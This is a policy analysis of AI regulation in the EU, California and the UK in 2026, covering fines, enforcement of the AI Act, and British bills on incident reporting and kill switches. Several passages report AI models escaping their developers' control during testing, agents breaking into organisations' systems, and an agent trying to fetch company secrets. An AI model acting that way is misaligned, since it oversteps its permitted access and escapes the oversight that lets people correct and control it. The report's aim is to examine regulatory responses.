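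The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period. If a company committed an infringement in July 2026 and received a request about it that October, the Commission would have until October 2031. More requests could extend the deadline to July 2036 at the latest, ten years after the infringement, plus any time the case spends in court. If an infringement is continuing, the five years start when it ends.

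### The size of the penalties

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year, the maximum fine is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory have to pay 15% of it. Both figures are maximums, and when setting a fine the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, and any commitments the company made under the Code.

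SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum penalty equals about 11 days of revenue. One episode could involve several violations, for example if the company failed to report it, ignored its own safety framework and made a false statement about the risk, but even ten violations would cost at most $10 million.

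Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a large company, a $1 million fine is probably less than the commercial damage from admitting to a serious incident, so the law relies more on the company's fear of being caught in a cover-up than on the fine.

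An early dispute about SB 53 concerned a safety framework rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. If the case went to court, a judge might have to interpret a text that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

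### EU enforcement so far

The AI Office sent one set of its first formal requests, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq.

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent the first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives 24 August, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. The first requests therefore probably went out on 24 August, and the news probably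 became public on 29 August.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The European Commission says its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. Virkkunen told the panel that one question in the first requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

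Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission had asked the two companies in October whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

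Two separate press reports give the October date for these later questions, but the Commission's own statements do not confirm it. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests, but she named no companies, and the subjects she listed were the same as in August. In December a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission was assessing replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

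On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. The spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Proceedings would make a fine possible but would not mean the Commission had found an infringement. By early December, as far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a provider of a general-purpose model or restricted a model's sale.

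The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for violating them until 2 August 2026, after some of the breaches had happened. A company could argue that a fine for something it did in May or July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as a missing report or an unrepaired weakness in containment.

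The AI Office also has limited staff for a long legal fight. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they have many other duties. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, has called for more technical experts and for political backing to "deliver decisive enforcement".

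### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence in the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

The Commission has given at least three accounts of when the law applies. It told Soares in September that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. In October Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reported. An unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would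 once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Under the first version, a developer could break the law by testing a dangerous model in a badly secured environment, even if nothing went wrong. Under the third, the same carelessness would become unlawful only after the model escaped, which is too late for a law meant to prevent harm.

Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament reject the Commission's view. They argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation". Its main concepts concern companies that put products on a market, and he sees no consensus on how those concepts apply to a model in testing.

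Under the Act's wording, a model that escapes probably does not come within the law by doing so. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks into a website has not supplied the model to that website. The research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission argue that the Act applies. But the Act defines such testing as a way to gather data outside a laboratory, and a company that loses control of a model has not chosen to test it there.

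A better argument relies on the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI had built its research model from the same run as a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and that the duties applied to all its versions. The same would be true if any of the Claude models in Anthropic's tests was already available to customers. The companies know these technical facts best, so the power to demand information is especially valuable. The argument also depends on the guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

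The Commission could also focus on the models the companies sell instead of the ones that escaped. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU and must assess the risk of losing control of them. If they used the same containment and monitoring for released and unreleased models, an escape would be evidence that their precautions were inadequate. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would need a less ambitious reading of the Act, but the Commission would have to prove a connection to models on the market.

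There is a reasonable case for exempting research, because developers often learn what a model can do by letting it attempt dangerous tasks in an isolated environment, and heavy paperwork could discourage useful experiments. But the isolation has to work, and a duty to contain powerful models during tests would protect outsiders without requiring the models to be safe, much as strict rules allow laboratories to study dangerous viruses.

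California has less difficulty with unreleased models, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by how it is trained rather than whether it is sold. However, most reportable incidents under SB 53 require injury or catastrophic harm. A law that combined California's coverage of unreleased models with the EU's broader definition of an incident would have applied to the Hugging Face breach without a dispute over the word "market". The EU could adopt California's coverage by amending the Act. Otherwise, the Court of Justice may have to settle the question if the Commission fines one of the companies and it appeals.

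## Why the United Kingdom tests models without an AI statute

The British government created an expert testing institute in 2023 and left legislation for later. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 neither Keir Starmer's government nor Andy Burnham's had introduced a bill to create them. The nearest substitute is a cybersecurity bill. In October 2026, the government proposed adding a clause on AI to it.

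### The 2023 white paper and the institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, or policy statement, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields. They did not propose an AI act or an AI regulator, arguing that rigid new laws could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

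This approach works reasonably well for a biased hiring program, because Britain already has laws on discrimination and data protection, and regulators to enforce them. But no existing regulator was responsible for the training of a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon. Sunak's government responded by hiring experts. In spring 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier models, which became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

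Ministers did not need a new act of Parliament to create the taskforce or the institute, because a British government can set up a unit inside a department, recruit staff and spend money that Parliament has already approved. The taskforce became an institute in little more than six months, whereas the EU's AI Act took over three years to get from proposal to entry into force. The drawback is that later ministers can rename, redirect or close such a body just as easily.

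In February 2024, Sunak's government accepted in its response to the white paper consultation that every country would eventually have to legislate, once governments understood the risks better.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Starmer's government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session. The planned bills included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but not an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

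The government's priorities changed in February 2025. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and a few days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The renaming made no legal difference to developers. Later that month the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. By June 2025 they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the legislation until 2026 at the earliest.

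That bill did not appear either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards a bill under Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes AI as a marginal issue for him at first. He has since taken personal charge of it. He gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table and will chair the new Cabinet committee on AI.

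### Documented and inferred causes

The reliance on existing regulators is the best-documented cause, because ministers set it out in the white paper and still defend it. The government rejected Lord Birt's 2026 proposal for a single cyber resilience regulator, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Existing regulators are still extending their work to AI. The Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported that the data protection regulator was consulting on AI in online advertising, and that a group of digital regulators had written to ministers about personal AI agents. In the data protection regulator's view, AI advertising creates no new obligations but changes how companies must meet existing ones. The reliance on existing regulators explains why Britain has no general AI act, but not why it has no law for frontier developers, whose training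 runs fall outside every regulator's remit.

Brexit made the British approach legally possible. The AI Act would apply directly in the United Kingdom if the country were still in the EU. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that Britain no longer has to follow the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and has chosen a narrower, less prescriptive bill. Ministers may have wanted to use the same freedom in AI, but that is only an inference. Brexit also left Parliament free to write a different AI law instead of none.

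The slow progress of the cyber bill shows how scarce parliamentary time can be. The government announced it in July 2024 and introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Ministers had to carry it over into a new session in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (2026). It had still not passed on 30 November, 28 months after the announcement. A data bill also went back and forth between the two Houses of Parliament over AI and copyright. It is therefore plausible that other bills took the time an AI bill would have needed. But the government later found time for 64 amendments of its own to the cyber bill, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

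Britain's dependence on American companies is partly documented. Narayan has said that other countries are developing much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and national security, according to ITPro. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose model developer and cannot risk losing quick access to American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. The Guardian's sources linked the 2025 delay to relations with Washington, but ministers have not officially said that they dropped the promised bill for fear of losing access or investment.

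The institute's success may also have reduced the pressure to legislate, though this is an inference. As long as developers let the institute test their models early, ministers could point to real oversight without passing a controversial law. Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

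Britain had already left the EU, and its sector regulators were already at work, when Labour promised binding rules in 2024. These facts can explain why Britain started without an AI law, but not why the government later put off the one it had promised. The change in American policy in early 2025 fits the timing of the delay better.

### The plans of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, the government announced a set of measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) contains three that could affect the law or lead to new duties:

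- changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI risks, including agents that evade human oversight
- a way to identify and report serious AI incidents
- a way to identify and report near misses, and learn from them quickly

Ministers promised only to explore or consider these changes, but some of the practical work was more definite. Officials were already planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Ministers also decided to extend two pilots that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. They promised to support AI verification, meaning methods of checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system.

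Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the reporting plan might place the duty to report only on victims, such as operators of essential services, and not on AI companies. A hospital might then have to report a break-in by an AI agent, while the developer that held the agent's records would have no duty to share them.

Narayan also said that AI would be a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He argued that no country can isolate itself when developers openly distribute increasingly capable models. This is a sound argument for international rules, but British duties on companies operating in Britain would have some effect in the meantime.

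### The cyber bill since October

As introduced, the cyber bill updated 2018 rules for essential services and extended them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and critical suppliers. It was not about AI developers. The organisations it covers must report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They face fines linked to their turnover for serious breaches. In a speech presenting the bill, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister described the existing rules as deliberately precise and said, "We regulate only where we must".

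The government moved faster than its October announcement suggested. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will set the details in secondary legislation (rules they make under an act) after consulting industry.

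Smith and Miller describe the reach of this clause quite differently. Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith wrote before the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, debated the clause, and Miller wrote after the House of Commons had considered the result. The clause's practical reach could still be broad or narrow, because much depends on the secondary legislation. Even as Smith describes it, the power works through cybersecurity and essential services, so it might not cover a model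 that helps someone design a biological weapon.

Smith also complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one day when Parliament could realistically scrutinise it. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that the Commons got another chance on 24 November, when MPs voted on one of the Lords' changes. The debate still supports her broader concern, because when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

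Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents and could gain from stricter rules, identified two weaknesses. A business that never supervised its agents could argue that it had not lost oversight of them. Reporting near misses also remains voluntary. HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Because this caused no incident, the government might never hear of a similar case at another company.

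On 30 November, Downing Street said that the government would pass the bill and table a further amendment committing it to review whether government services should follow the new rules. The bill's omission of those services had become embarrassing after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled. The autumn budget added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street's summary of the bill mentioned no duty on developers to let AISI test their models.

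### Proposals for more law

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with a new statutory system of oversight. The committee considered existing legislation unequipped to manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Its concerns went beyond catastrophe, so the bill it wanted would cover much more than frontier models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a regulator that could delay releases, which was closer to Labour's original promise.

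Lord Tarassenko proposed a smaller step, three amendments to the cyber bill that would have given AISI statutory powers. AISI would have kept its existing experts and no longer depended on developers' consent. But companies might have spoken less freely to an institute that could act against them. To avoid this problem, the Commons committee proposed keeping the testing institute separate from the regulator.

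Other parliamentarians wanted emergency powers. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse using it, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the Lords in September.

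The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. A British order could not switch off a model running in an American data centre, which is why Mondaq argued that such a measure needs international agreement. But an order could stop a dangerous system hosted in Britain, and the government could seek both the domestic power and an international agreement.

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced on 8 September, went much further. It would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system able to cause serious damage to British security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the relevant human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will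 The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

A developer might not know that a system met the bill's definition of superintelligence until after building it. The rules on precursors would therefore matter more than the ban itself, and they could affect ordinary AI research if officials interpreted them broadly. Sobel's bill would also require Britain to champion an international agreement on a ban. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, defended the ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that slowing development would not remove the danger and that governments needed to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. If he is right about the danger, testing finished models comes too late, but the ban could prevent valuable research if he is wrong.

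According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. A private member's bill, one introduced by an individual MP, rarely becomes law without government support. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. The bill had not become law by early December, and Burnham's proposals of 30 November did not include a ban.

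### The government's case for testing first

Ministers' oldest argument is that they need to understand AI before they can regulate it well. This was persuasive in 2023, because the government had few people who could examine a frontier model, but it is less persuasive after three years of testing. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain. The institute cannot say exactly when or how this would happen, but uncertainty about the timing is a poor reason to leave incident reports and access to models voluntary, since requiring both would help to reduce that uncertainty.

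The government also argues that the technology changes too quickly for detailed statutes. In March 2026, the Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one whose supplier has not assessed that risk, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots…*. The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, opposed the offence because he said there was "no stable technological line" between types of chatbot. For the same reason, he preferred to give ministers a broad power to amend online safety law later. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the offence, replied that the government's version created powers without promising any protection.

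Both had a point, but Hanson's argument is about how to write a law, not whether to have one. Parliament could require frontier developers to report serious incidents and give AISI access, while leaving thresholds and test methods to secondary legislation. The government chose a similar structure for its own clause in the cyber bill.

The remaining argument is that Britain could lose access to the best models if it regulates. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so other laws and commercial decisions must account for some of the delays, and the figures do not show how much a statute would add. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between the EU and Britain, which is far from certain,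 its effect would be four percentage points.

The opposite view is that Britain should use its market as leverage. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, said the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would work if companies valued British customers more than they disliked the duty. A short list of duties that developers already meet in the EU would be easier to impose than a new approval process, because it would add little cost.

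Burnham's proposals now resemble the duties campaigners want. He is asking other countries to agree that people should be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, and that AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the experts could work inside AI companies. When Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned him about AI, asked whether the companies would accept these principles, Burnham said he had drawn them partly from conversations with the companies, some of which wanted governments to intervene. He did not say that any company had agreed to them.

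Britain hopes to agree these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). AISI will publish proposed technical standards before then. Even a successful summit might not settle the British argument, because an international agreement does not change domestic law by itself, and Parliament would still have to legislate if the government wanted the compact to bind developers in Britain.

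## Why the European Union wrote binding law and then delayed parts of it

The European Union's main power over technology companies is to write common rules for its single market, whereas British ministers could set up a testing institute just by hiring people. The AI Act began in 2021 as a law about risky uses of AI, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. On 27 July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, but its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, as planned.

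### A law for the single market

The EU can act only where its treaties allow it. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between its 27 member states. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, some member states were already considering their own rules. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal warned that differing national rules could fragment the market and leave companies less certain of the law.

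The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A directive would have left each national parliament to write its own version, and some of the differences between national laws would have returned.

The EU also had decades of practice regulating the safety of products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks its product against general safety requirements, keeps documents showing that it complies and remains responsible after the sale. Standards bodies write the technical details. The AI Act borrows much of this system, including the concept of "placing on the market", although it calls the responsible company a "provider" instead of a manufacturer.

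In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the predecessor of Article 114 did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. Some legal scholars have doubted that Article 114 can support the AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI by public authorities, since such bans do little to remove barriers to trade. Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* argues that the EU now uses the article to regulate the common market in ways that protect the public, as well as to open it. Article 114 supports the rules for general-purpose models more clearly than it supports the bans, because companies sell these models across the EU.

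The Act's legal basis helps explain why it is hard to apply to models that escape during testing. The treaties also leave national security to the member states, so the Commission would find it hard to follow Britain in building a testing body around intelligence staff.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring, and required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. Most other AI would have had no new duties.

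A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because it has no single intended purpose. Member states had started to discuss the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week after the release, their governments agreed a position that would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", including risk assessment, testing and disclosure of copyrighted training data.

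The Parliament had a practical reason to regulate developers directly. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. A law that covered only how models are used would have put the burden on companies with little control over the risk.

### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, the EU's three largest countries, Germany, France and Italy, objected. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology. Euractiv (2023) reported that companies would at first have faced no sanctions for breaking the codes.

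Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the three governments argued the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. The original proposal took the same approach, but rules based on intended use miss dangerous abilities that no provider would list as an intended use.

France also had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies were developing foundation models and lobbied against strict rules. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

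Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. All providers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, and only those whose models posed systemic risk would have stricter ones. The Commission expected the compute threshold for the stricter duties, 10^25 operations, to cover only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini at the time, so European start-ups could expect to avoid them, at least at first.

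The final Act included the codes the three governments wanted, which companies could use to meet legal duties that the Commission could enforce with fines. Those fines would start a year after the duties took effect in August 2025. This delay was part of the 2024 law and was separate from the later postponement.

### Who wrote the Code, and what changed

Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice because nobody had settled how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Europe's standards bodies normally work out such details, but they take years, and the new duties were set to apply 12 months after the Act entered into force. A code could be ready sooner and was easier to revise.

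The AI Office probably asked independent experts to lead the drafting partly because it was new and short of specialists. Putting them in charge also made it harder to accuse the companies of writing their own rules. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and companies, researchers and campaigners commented on each. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began.

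One of the clearest changes between drafts concerned discrimination. The first draft would have required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In February 2025, senior executives at Meta and Google publicly called the draft Code unworkable or a step in the wrong direction. The third draft, in March, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary.

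The final Code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four they all have to analyse, but discrimination is not one of those four.

The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but it does not prove that the companies' objections caused the change. The drafters also had a legal reason to narrow the list, because the Act reserves its strictest duties for risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had been invited to special workshops with the drafters while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Developers had knowledge that the drafters needed, but also the most to gain from weaker rules.

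The United States government also lobbied against the Code, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object. The final Code still kept most of its duties on catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole text, while Meta refused to sign.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the main parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. But on 19 November, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested delaying the high-risk rules. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

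| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
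| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to apply once technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the Parliament and the member states were converging on fixed dates instead by spring 2026. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension.

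A dispute over products that already have their own safety laws held up the agreement (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Negotiators settled the dispute in May, partly by taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the member states followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force less than a week before the high-risk duties would have applied.

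The EU's official reason for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this could have raised companies' costs too far to justify keeping the original date. The claim about national authorities is well supported. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing a European Parliament briefing).

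Neither problem affected frontier developers in the same way. The Code for their rules was already finished, and the Commission is their only supervisor, so it did not have to wait for 27 countries to appoint regulators. This probably best explains why the EU delayed one part of the Act but not the other.

The Omnibus even strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate. However, the Commission lost a minor power to give the Code general validity throughout the EU by a formal act. Legislators considered this step unnecessary because the Code has limited legal effect.

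### Competitiveness and the Draghi report

The readiness problem explains the timing of the delay, but the Commission also had a broader political aim. Its memorandum on the Omnibus describes the proposal as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation.

Much of that programme came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In September 2024 he published a report on Europe's weak growth and its lag behind the United States in technology. He blamed scarce investment and a divided market, among other causes, but also criticised the number and complexity of EU digital laws. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop a proposed directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

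A year after his report, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. He did not ask to pause the rules for general-purpose models, and said that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified developers' responsibilities. The Omnibus made much the same distinction, delaying the high-risk rules but not those for general-purpose models.

Most of the companies that gain time from the delay do not build frontier models. They include German manufacturers, Spanish banks and American recruitment firms. A competitiveness policy aimed at ordinary European businesses would likely have this result.

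### American pressure

The Trump administration has opposed EU technology law since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit that February, and later that month Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that target American technology companies. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

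The threats continued after the Omnibus. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In September the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, offered cooperation on AI but said Washington would not accept regulation that stopped American companies from beating China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

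Avoiding American tariffs was probably not the EU's main reason for delaying parts of the AI Act. The EU left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If American pressure had been the main cause, those rules should have been the first to be delayed. The pressure did come at the right time, however, and may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the law.

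The pressure could still affect enforcement, because the Commission can keep its legal powers but hesitate to fine an American company while it negotiates over steel. The researchers and campaigners who wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen before 2 August seem to have feared this, since they argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

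### The case against the delay

Before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe argued in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that the EU's deregulatory turn risked weakening democratic safeguards without solving Europe's real problems. She identified these as underfunding, separate national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. She also feared that the EU would lose influence abroad. Companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because the market is too large to ignore, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, but other countries have less reason to copy a law that the EU itself is retreating from.

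The Commission's figures give some support to her point about money. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training models, but estimates that "tech sovereignty" as a whole needs at least €500 billion. Delaying rules on hiring software does nothing to close that gap, but it could help smaller firms, which would otherwise have had to guess what the law required and pay lawyers to check.

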